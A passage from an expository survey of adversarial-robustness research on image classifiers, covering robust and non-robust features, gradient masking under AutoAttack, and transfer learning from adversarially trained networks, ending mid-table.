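where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 1.46. The classifier's input gradient points along its weights, and its angle to the line between the class means shrinks from 76° to 49°. Following the gradient therefore leads more directly from one class to the other, which may be part of the reason why robust networks have recognisable gradients.

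### The robust dataset

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead kept only what a robust network uses, by inverting its representation. On CIFAR-10, the procedure was as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and write g(x) for its representation of an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, draw another training image at random, regardless of its class.
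3. Starting from the random image, search for an image z that minimises ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂. The search takes 1,000 gradient steps and keeps all pixel values in the valid range.
4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images with the ordinary loss.

Suppose x shows a bird and the random image shows a truck. The search turns the truck into something like the bird, and the label stays "bird". Faint patterns from the truck may survive, but they don't help to predict the label, because a truck is equally likely to be the starting image for any label. This argument assumes that the search doesn't change features outside the robust network's representation. Ilyas and colleagues could not check this assumption directly.

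As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in the first step. The rebuilt images mostly resembled the random starting images, so a picture that looks like a truck might carry the label "bird". They also made versions of both datasets in which the images started from noise.

The table gives accuracy on the original, unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. The attack is PGD with an ℓ2 budget.

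| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Same, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

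The control shows that the new network's robustness comes from the robust network's features, not from rebuilding images alone. However, at a budget of 0.5, the new network reached less than a third of the adversarially trained network's accuracy when the search started from photographs. New networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the images do not simply encode the robust network's weights.

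Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the loss by attacking the new network on different sets of images, with a budget of 0.25. Its accuracy under attack was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop is a failure to generalise to new images, and the second comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images.

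### Mislabelled images and the replies of 2019

Ilyas and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether non-robust features help to classify new images. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then gave the image that wrong label. In one version, the wrong class was always the next in the list, so they perturbed every cat image slightly towards "deer" and labelled it "deer".

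Every label in this dataset looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, while guessing would give 10%. If the network had learned from what people see, it would have repeated the shifted labels, calling cats "deer" for example, but it did so on only 16.2% of test images. When a robust network guided the perturbations instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The perturbations made for a standard network therefore contain patterns that predict the true class of new images, as the definition of a useful, non-robust feature requires.

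With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%. Gabriel Goh pointed out in a published comment that this version has a leak. Robust features start out uncorrelated with the random labels, but a small perturbation can make them slightly correlated. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but replied that the version with the fixed shift rules this out because its robust features predict the wrong class.

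In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. These examples exploit peculiarities of one network, not patterns in the data. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this too, and said they had never meant to blame adversarial examples on the dataset alone. They claimed that fixing such peculiarities would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples as long as useful, non-robust features exist.

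Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network merely learns to copy the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features through images was exactly their hypothesis, and that it could work only if those features were useful on new images. Gorton and Lewis later proposed that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of the network's useful circuits. This would also explain why training on the perturbations helps, without treating the faint patterns as features in their own right.

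### Non-robust features in other kinds of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a real feature should be useful for more than supervised classification. They compared it with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- **Contrastive learning** gives similar representations to altered versions of the same image.
- **Masked image modelling** hides patches of an image and predicts them from the rest.
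- **Diffusion models** learn to remove noise from images.

After training with each method, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its representations, using the labels of the same dataset. They divided the test accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images, and took the lowest ratio over the four methods T:

$$\min_T \frac{\text{accuracy after learning from the rebuilt images with } T}{\text{accuracy after learning from ordinary images with } T}$$

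On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for images rebuilt with a robust network and 0.307 for images rebuilt with a standard one. Robust features therefore remained useful in every method, while non-robust features lost most of their value outside supervised learning. Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to supervised learning, where they gave 18.71% accuracy, compared with 60.02% in contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

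Adversarial examples showed a similar division, transferring well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained with different methods. In one test, attacking the classification loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 0.78%, while attacking the contrastive loss lowered it only to 70.31%. The division is not absolute, because a simplified contrastive attack, which just pushed an image's representation away from its original position, lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

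These results limit the importance of non-robust features but do not refute their original definition, which requires only correlation with the label. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern when the visible content explains far more of the image, so the linear classifier has almost nothing to predict the label from. Its low score may therefore be due more to what these methods discard than to any lack of predictive value in the pattern.

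By the same reasoning, label-free training on the robust dataset might still make a network sensitive to non-robust patterns. The dataset's construction breaks the link between these patterns and the labels but leaves the patterns from the starting images in place. Li and colleagues trained networks with the three label-free methods on robust datasets and found that the resulting classifiers had almost no robustness to AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, whether the features came from a supervised or a contrastive robust network.

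### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

Before AutoAttack existed, Ilyas and colleagues tested their network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a second loss function, and accuracy stopped falling at about 48% for a budget of 0.25. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, applied AutoAttack to new networks trained on the published robust dataset and found that nearly all the robustness disappeared. Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting and mirroring the training images. They then rebuilt the dataset and measured the difference augmentation made. The table compares the three studies at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5.

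| Study and new network | Augmentation | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas, ResNet-50 | Yes | 85.40% | 21.85% | – |
| Tsilivis, small convolutional network | No | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% |
| Tsilivis, VGG-11 | No | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% |
| Tsilivis, ResNet-20 | No | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% |
| Li, ResNet-18 | No | 77.82% | – | 8.24% |
| Li, ResNet-18 | Yes | 81.79% | – | 19.49% |

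With augmentation, Li and colleagues' network kept 19.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. The earlier figure was so probably not much inflated, although the networks and the rebuilt images differ. Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, the augmented network kept 12.37% accuracy. Training on the robust dataset makes a supervised network somewhat more robust, but far less than adversarial training does.

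The networks of Tsilivis and colleagues failed because of gradient masking. On the published dataset, their small convolutional network kept 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.07%. The networks had become extremely confident on nearly every test image, so their gradients almost vanished on images they classified correctly.

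A network's confidence can keep PGD from finding an adversarial example. If a network gives three classes the scores 40, 10 and 0, it assigns the wrong classes a total probability of about 10⁻¹³. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks in the same proportion and can round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. AutoAttack's other version of PGD uses a loss based on ratios of score differences. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves these ratios unchanged, so this loss does not flatten as the network grows more confident.

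Tsilivis and colleagues' training choices probably made the masking worse. They trained most of the CIFAR-10 networks for up to 2,000 epochs, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues' supervised networks, and chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under attacks such as PGD. Choosing the learning rate this way favours networks whose gradients mislead PGD. Their results show that a robust dataset does not protect against this failure, but they do not show that every network trained on one will fail completely.

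All three studies measured the transfer mainly by accuracy. They did not test whether the new networks' input gradients were recognisable or sparse, so it is unclear whether training on the rebuilt images also transfers those properties.

### Optimising the training images directly

Building the robust dataset still requires an adversarially trained network. Tsilivis and colleagues tried to do without one. Their method, adv-KIP, optimises the training images directly to make a classifier robust after ordinary training on them.

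Optimising a dataset in this way would normally mean retraining a network after every small change to the images. The team avoided this with kernel regression, which gives the trained classifier in a single formula:

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)^{\top} K(X,X)^{-1}\, Y$$

X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures the similarity between images. The method uses the neural tangent kernel. Kernel regression with this kernel describes how infinitely wide networks train. Because the formula contains X explicitly, software can compute how the loss on a test image depends on every pixel of every training image.

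Each round of adv-KIP runs PGD on a batch of ordinary images against the current kernel classifier, then adjusts the training images and their labels to lower the loss on the attacked batch. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, one kernel classifier's accuracy under PGD rose from 0.07% to 42.94%, while its clean accuracy fell from 98.46% to 97.67%. The optimised digits still looked much like the originals.

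The team then trained ordinary networks on the optimised images. The ℓ∞ budget in the table is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network, optimised images | 98.15% | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, small network, adversarial | 99.11% | 95.82% | 88.77% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, optimised images | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
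| CIFAR-10, small network, adversarial | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, optimised images | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, adversarial | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, the small networks appeared more robust than adversarially trained ones, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the kernel classifier's gradients shrink as the images changed. The optimisation had evidently produced data that defeated PGD by making gradients vanish. Replacing the inner attack's loss with one less sensitive to confidence did not help much, and neither did training towards a balance of clean and robust accuracy. With these changes, the best average accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.58%.

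At a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.25, a VGG-11 trained on the optimised CIFAR-10 images kept 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.33% for one trained on the published robust dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a standard VGG-11 under the same attack, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy was due to either dataset.

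## Reusing robust weights to gain accuracy on new tasks

Engineers can also bring a robust network's features to a new task by keeping the network's weights, without rebuilding any images. Salman and colleagues tested whether this improves accuracy. There was reason to doubt it would, because Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, and adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 62.8% for a version adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

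### Results on twelve datasets

The team used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 that were two and four times as wide. For each architecture, they trained a standard network and robust networks with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to twelve datasets, some of which have classes that differ only in detail, such as models of aircraft or species of birds.

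They tried both fixed-feature transfer ("frozen" in the table) and full-network fine-tuning, training for 150 epochs with the same settings. For each dataset, the table shows accuracy with the best architecture and, for the robust networks, the best budget. The researchers chose these using one set of training runs and measured accuracy on ten other runs, so lucky runs don't explain the gains.

| Dataset | Frozen, robust | Frozen, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Fine-tuned, standard |
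|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Cars | 51.35% | 44.54% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.80% | 56.02% | 64.97% | 63.90% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.54% | 90.01% | 95.67% | 94.85% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 50.75% | 48.40% | 76.41% | 75.90% |
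| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.16% | 82.87% | 87.92% | 86.54% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
| Pets | 92.08% | 91.92% | 94.36% | 94.43% |
| Textures | 70.38% | 70.32% | 77.05% | 76.11% |

With frozen features, the robust networks beat the standard ones by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but by almost nothing on Flowers, Pets and Textures. Fine-tuning reduced the two largest leads to about 1 and 3 points. The robust networks still led by about half a point or more on eight datasets, and the two kinds of network were less than 0.2 points apart on the other four. A standard network can evidently learn most of what it lacks if training can change its weights.

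The researchers also used ResNet-50 weights as the starting point for systems that locate objects in photographs or trace their outlines. Here too, they compared one standard network with the best of several robust ones, and the robust one did better on every task.

All the results on new tasks, including those in the appendices, are for unattacked images. Salman and colleagues contrast their aim with that of earlier work, which sought to keep a network robust after reuse.

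### Accuracy, width and the training budget

Salman and colleagues proposed that robustness and ImageNet accuracy both help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness and lowers accuracy. To separate the two effects, they trained six more architectures with the same ℓ2 budget of 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. As ImageNet accuracy rose from 41.0% to 66.1% across these networks, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 96.0% to 98.7%. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. A more accurate robust network should therefore transfer better than a less accurate one trained with the same budget.

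However, a budget of 3 was too large for most of the other datasets. DenseNet-161, the most accurate of the six architectures, gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100 from robust training, but lost 2.7 on Pets and 2.2 on Flowers. Salman and colleagues found that the best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better on the other datasets.

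Wider robust networks also transferred better, whereas standard networks stopped improving or got worse. With frozen features, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of robust ResNet-50s trained with a perturbation budget of 3 rose from 94.8% to 95.1% and then 95.5% as their width doubled and doubled again. The accuracy of standard ResNet-50s rose from 79.6% to 81.3%, then fell to 79.8%.

The detailed results suggest caution about the widest standard network. Adversarial training with a budget of only 0.01 raised its frozen-feature accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, this budget would change each colour value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. The same budget produced no comparable jump in the three narrower networks and barely changed the widest network's ImageNet accuracy. Some other difference between the training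 runs might explain the jump better than robustness does.

On Food, SUN397, Birdsnap and Caltech-256, the table shows gains of 2.3 to 3.6 points, but within each of the three narrower architectures, robust training added at most slightly more than one point. Much of the reported advantage on these datasets therefore depends on the widest network. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are large in all four architectures.

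### Image resolution

CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the networks take images 224 pixels wide. Enlarging an image to seven times its width turns each pixel into a block of about 49 pixels, so a difference of ℓ2 length d between two images becomes a difference of about 7d. A network trained to be robust to changes up to length 3 in large images would be robust to changes up to only about 0.4 in the original CIFAR images. But the same network might be insensitive to details that distinguish two kinds of bird in a sharp photograph.

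Salman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes that differ in a single pixel, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a robust network has learned to ignore the difference if δ is smaller than its training budget. The best budget should therefore be smaller for tasks that depend on finer detail.

To test this, the team reduced every image in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with frozen features. Each pair lists the standard network's result first, then the result for the robust network with the best budget.

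| Dataset | Original images | Images reduced to 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% → 94.8% | 79.6% → 94.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0% → 91.1% | 56.6% → 78.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.2% → 82.5% | 42.7% → 59.8% |
| Pets | 90.9% → 91.3% | 54.0% → 70.2% |
| Flowers | 91.3% → 91.3% | 66.7% → 78.3% |
| Food | 65.5% → 66.0% | 36.5% → 46.5% |
| SUN397 | 54.7% → 54.8% | 23.6% → 33.9% |
| Textures | 68.1% → 70.2% | 41.3% → 44.3% |

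Shrinking the images gave robust networks large advantages where they had had almost none. On Pets, the gain grew from 0.4 to 16 points. The best budgets also rose, mostly to between 1 and 5, as on CIFAR. Salman and colleagues treat the experiment as support for their hypothesis about fine detail, though not as proof.

The results also suggest a simpler explanation for the CIFAR gains. A standard ImageNet network relies partly on fine detail, which enlarged small images lack, and adversarial training reduces that reliance. Low resolution is evidently enough to produce a gain as large as the one on CIFAR-10. The experiment can't measure the gain on sharp pictures of the same objects, because CIFAR has none.

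Fine-tuning also closed much of this gap. With reduced images and all weights trainable, the standard ResNet-50 reached 82.3% on Pets and the best robust one reached 83.7%. The robust network kept a larger lead on Caltech-101, 86.6% to 82.2%.

If low resolution explains the gain, training on blurred ImageNet pictures should also help, without adversarial attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this with two convolutional networks in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*. They blurred the training images, or shrank and re-enlarged them, then trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10. Both treatments improved the team's measure of transfer but made the networks less robust to PGD on ImageNet.

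That measure is relative. It is a network's accuracy on the new task minus its accuracy on the original task, minus the same difference for a standard network. Suppose a standard network scores 70% on ImageNet and 76% on CIFAR-10, while a network trained on blurred images scores 65% and 76%. The second network gets a relative gain of 5 points although it is no better on CIFAR-10. But Xu and colleagues report that simple regularisation sometimes gave higher absolute accuracy than either standard or adversarial training, so the effect isn't only a product of the measure.

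### Small target datasets

Reused weights are most useful when the new task has few labelled images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training images from 100 to 25,600. They started from one standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

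The team retrained the final layer, either alone or with the last one, three or nine blocks of convolutional layers. Including repeated runs, this produced 14,400 networks. Retraining one or three blocks generally worked best. With three blocks, the network trained with the ℓ2 budget was more accurate than the standard one on all six datasets, especially when training images were scarce. It also learned faster, and was more accurate on every dataset after 11 and 21 epochs of training on 3,200 images. The largest gains were on SVHN and KMNIST, which differ most from ImageNet.

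All six datasets consist of small images that the researchers had to enlarge, so these gains may have the same source as Salman and colleagues' gains on CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues link the robust network's advantage to coarse visual information. They shrank the images in Caltech-101 to 32 by 32 pixels and, in a separate test, filtered out their finest detail. After fine-tuning, the robust network reached 83.7% accuracy on the small images and 85.3% on the filtered ones, compared with 79.1% and 80.7% for the standard network.

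They also used Stylized ImageNet, in which pictures keep their shapes but take on the textures of paintings. Without further training, the robust network classified 20.1% of these pictures correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. Relying less on texture may explain part of the robust network's advantage, but probably not all of it. Salman and colleagues trained networks on Stylized ImageNet to make them less sensitive to texture, and adversarially trained networks still transferred better than these on every dataset in the comparison.

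Utrera and colleagues then estimated which of 3,200 CIFAR-10 training images had most influenced each prediction. The most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The two networks differed in accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. The robust network seems to learn each class more from images of that class, which fits the idea that its features are closer to what people recognise. This result doesn't establish that recognisable features cause the higher accuracy, since resemblance in coarse shape and colour could produce both effects.

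### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) report clear losses as well as gains in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They trained new classifiers on the frozen features of ImageNet ResNet-50 networks. For the robust network, they used only one ℓ2 budget, 3.

| New task | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 76.90% | 50.46% |
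| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% |
| MNIST | 98.03% | 93.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.09% | 86.38% |
| Flowers | 93.15% | 95.48% |
| Cars | 40.47% | 50.12% |
| Indoor scenes | 63.06% | 72.84% |
| Birds | 35.91% | 53.58% |
| Dogs | 66.25% | 88.39% |

The losses are compatible with the results of Salman and colleagues, who chose the best budget for each dataset. At a budget of 3, their robust ResNet-50 also did worse than the standard one on Cars (40.3% compared with 44.5%) and Flowers (86.5% compared with 91.3%). Reusing a published robust network without trying several budgets may therefore reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail.

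Terzi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between tasks. The dog pictures come from ImageNet itself, so a standard network's specialised features suit them well, whereas house numbers look very different from ImageNet's pictures. An automatic measure of the distance between datasets correlated with the robust network's advantage. But the four tasks on which the robust network did better also have small images, and the five on which it did worse have larger photographs, so the ImageNet results alone cannot separate the effect of distance from that of resolution.

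Experiments that start from CIFAR-100 are more informative because its images are also small. With frozen features, the robust network reached 70.6% on SVHN, compared with 55.6% for the standard one, and 95.0% on MNIST, compared with 79.5%. On CIFAR-10, which resembles CIFAR-100, the standard network did better, reaching 80.2% compared with 74.5%. Robust features can therefore transfer better to dissimilar tasks even when resolution hardly changes.

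Similarity has a different effect when transferring from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the robust network reached 44.9% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for the standard network. Terzi and colleagues suggest that a standard network trained on ten classes discards features needed for a hundred classes, while a robust network keeps more of them.

Even small changes to a frozen network can remove most of the gap. Batch normalisation layers rescale the activations in each channel using a few parameters per channel. Retraining these layers throughout the CIFAR-100 networks, along with the final classifier, raised SVHN accuracy to 91.3% for the robust network and 91.1% for the standard one. Retraining all the weights brought both to 96.6%. The standard network's poor result with frozen features therefore came largely from how its layers scaled the activations, since it had not lost the information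 needed to read house numbers.

### Information in the weights

Terzi and colleagues started from the observation that robust representations allow fairly accurate reconstruction of the whole image, even though robust networks have lower clean accuracy. This is puzzling because, according to an influential theory of learning called the information bottleneck, a good classifier keeps only the information about an image that its task requires.

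Terzi and colleagues answer by distinguishing the information a representation contains from the information the classifier uses. Stochastic gradient descent chooses images at random, which makes the weights fluctuate during training. They call information "effective" if it survives these fluctuations. Someone may be able to reconstruct a picture's background from a finished robust network, even though the network would lose that information if its weights shifted slightly.

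To quantify this, they use a matrix S that describes how sensitive the distribution of the representation z is to each direction of change in the image x. For a small perturbation of length ε, the largest change in this distribution is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1(S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of S, λ₁, gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Training a network to resist attacks therefore lowers this sensitivity, which, according to the theory, also reduces the effective information about the image.

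Random noise of the same length spreads over all n directions, so its effect depends on the average sensitivity, tr(S)/n. If a network were sensitive in only one of the 150,528 directions of an ImageNet picture, an attack would change the representation's distribution 150,528 times as much as noise would on average. Training with noise would then do little to reduce that sensitivity. This may be why Utrera and colleagues found that training on random noise improved transfer, but less than training on attacks did. They also found that training on one-step attacks improved transfer almost as much as training on twenty-step attacks.

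Terzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the weights of a ResNet-18 held about its training data, CIFAR-10. They measured how far the weights could move before the loss changed noticeably. The weights could move further when the network had been trained against larger perturbations, which suggests they held less information about the data. They argue that such a network depends less on the details of its original dataset, so its features should be useful for a wider range of tasks.

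The last step of this argument is the weakest. The theory does not predict which new tasks will benefit. A network that uses less information can lose details that a task needs, as the results on birds and dogs suggest. The measurements fit the explanation, but don't show that reducing information in the weights causes better transfer.

### Regularisation and signal strength

Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training helps because it regularises the network, meaning that it restricts the functions the network can learn. Let f be the part of the network that computes features, chosen from a set F, and let g be the final classifier. Their theorem limits how much worse the loss on the new task T can be than the loss on the source task S:

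$$\text{loss}_T - \text{loss}_S \;\le\; \sup_{f\in F}\Big|\min_g \text{loss}_S(g\circ f)-\min_g \text{loss}_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

A more restricted set F contains fewer functions on which the two tasks could differ, so the limit on the right shrinks or stays the same. Good transfer requires a low loss on the source task as well as a small difference in loss between the tasks, because a network that ignores its input may do about equally badly on both. Strong regularisation can raise the loss on the source task.

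In one experiment, the team forced the final layer to have large weights during ImageNet or CIFAR-10 training, which made the earlier layers produce smaller features. Relative transfer improved as robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Penalties on the feature layers also improved relative transfer, and strong penalties made the networks much less robust. Better relative transfer therefore doesn't require robustness. The experiments are weaker evidence about absolute accuracy, for the reason given earlier.

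*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a more specific mechanism, in a linear model with many source tasks. Each image is a signal plus noise, and the signals of all tasks lie in the same small set of directions. Learning a good representation means finding those directions. The algorithm fits a weight vector β of length at most 1 for each source task, then extracts the main directions that the vectors share.

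Let μ̂ be the average of yx over a task's training data, which estimates its signal. With the simple linear loss in this model, training against an ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\; -\langle\beta,\hat\mu\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$$

The best β points along μ̂, so the objective becomes −‖β‖₂(‖μ̂‖₂ − ε). β has its full length of 1 if the estimated signal is longer than ε and is zero if it is shorter. Suppose two tasks have signals of length 5 and 1. Ordinary training gives both weight vectors the same length, although noise distorts the weaker signal more. With ε = 2, adversarial training drops the weaker task, and the algorithm learns the shared directions from the stronger one. This can improve the shared representation, even though the robust classifier for the dropped task is useless.

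An ℓ∞ attack instead acts on each input feature separately. Its penalty is ε‖β‖₁, which sets the weight of every feature with an estimated signal below ε to zero. If only about s of p features carry a signal, one term in the error of the learned representation falls from order √p to order s, ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = 10,000 and s = 20, that is a drop from 100 to 20. Deng and colleagues also prove that ordinary training is close to the best possible when the tasks have neither varying signal strength nor sparse signals, so adversarial training cannot help much in that case.

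The model is very different from an ImageNet classifier, which has a single source task, many layers and a different loss. Deng and colleagues also ran experiments on real images, training networks on only 10% of ImageNet. Adversarial training raised frozen-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%. Adding the remaining 90% of the images, with labels predicted by a first network, raised accuracy to 78.8% for the standard network and 87.8% for the robust one. Adversarial training therefore gives a benefit that more data with imperfect labels does not, at least on a task with small images.

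### Attack norms and other kinds of network

Sparsity has a direct role in the ℓ∞ part of this theory but isn't needed in the ℓ2 part. Most of the robust networks in these transfer experiments were trained with ℓ2 budgets, and Lunk and colleagues found that such training did not make gradients sparser. Sparse gradients are therefore unlikely to explain these networks' advantage.

Networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets gain accuracy too. With frozen features, the accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.2% to 93.7% at a budget of 8/255, close to the 94.8% of the best ℓ2-trained version. Utrera and colleagues found that their ℓ2 budget of 3 worked better than both ℓ∞ budgets when they retrained three blocks. They also cite Shafahi and colleagues, whose ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network was less accurate than a standard one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These experiments differ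 in retraining method as well as budget, so the norm alone may not explain the disagreement.

The main comparisons used convolutional networks trained with labels, and their gains may not carry over to vision transformers or to networks trained without labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares how vulnerable ResNets trained with and without labels are to attack. Networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable on new tasks when only the final classifier changed. This correlation does not show whether adversarial training would make label-free networks more accurate on those tasks. Researchers could test this by training the same transformer or label-free network with and without attacks, then comparing the two versions on new tasks at several image resolutions.

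## Whether robustness survives when robust weights are reused

A reused network can be accurate on a new task and still have lost its resistance to attack. Salman and colleagues did not measure this resistance, but Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) did in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They took adversarially trained networks, trained them further on clean images only, and then attacked them. Any robustness in the new networks therefore came from the old weights.

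### Retraining one layer, several layers or the whole network

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues kept the task the same. They took Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network that they had trained in the same way. They divided each into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights and retrained those blocks on clean images. They then attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Resetting only the final classifier and the batch normalisation before it slightly raised robust accuracy, but as they reset more blocks, it suddenly dropped. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the deep representation.

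The team then moved robust networks to new tasks with fixed-feature transfer. A robust CIFAR-100 network with a new CIFAR-10 classifier reached 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% robust accuracy, while a standard network reused the same way reached 83.1% and 0.0%. Some robustness carried over, but much less than direct training provides. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under the same attack. More robustness carried over when the tasks were more similar. After adversarial training on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, a new classifier for the same half kept 25.2% robust accuracy, and one for the other half kept 15.9%.

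Frozen features from a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 gave robust accuracy of 22.7% on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 5/255. Adversarial training on the enlarged CIFAR images gave 53.1% and 29.5%. When the new task had very few images per class, however, frozen robust features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on that task, whether the training started from random or robust weights.

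An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows that gradient masking can look like transferred robustness. They put five hidden layers on top of a frozen standard ImageNet network, and its CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 6.6%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss does not flatten when a network becomes very confident, accuracy fell back to 0%. Networks with robust features stayed robust under this attack, however many layers the team added.

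Recognisable input gradients also transferred to CIFAR-100. The researchers judged by eye that the gradients looked like objects in networks with frozen robust ImageNet features, but not in networks with standard features.

Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images removed nearly all the robustness. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called Learning without Forgetting, which adds a penalty to the loss:

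$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_d\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2$$

Here z(x) is the representation of image x in the network being trained, and z₀(x) is its representation in the original robust network. The team trained only the new classifier for the first half of the iterations and all the layers for the second half. The table shows the results of transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength λ_d | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
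|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 (almost none) | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
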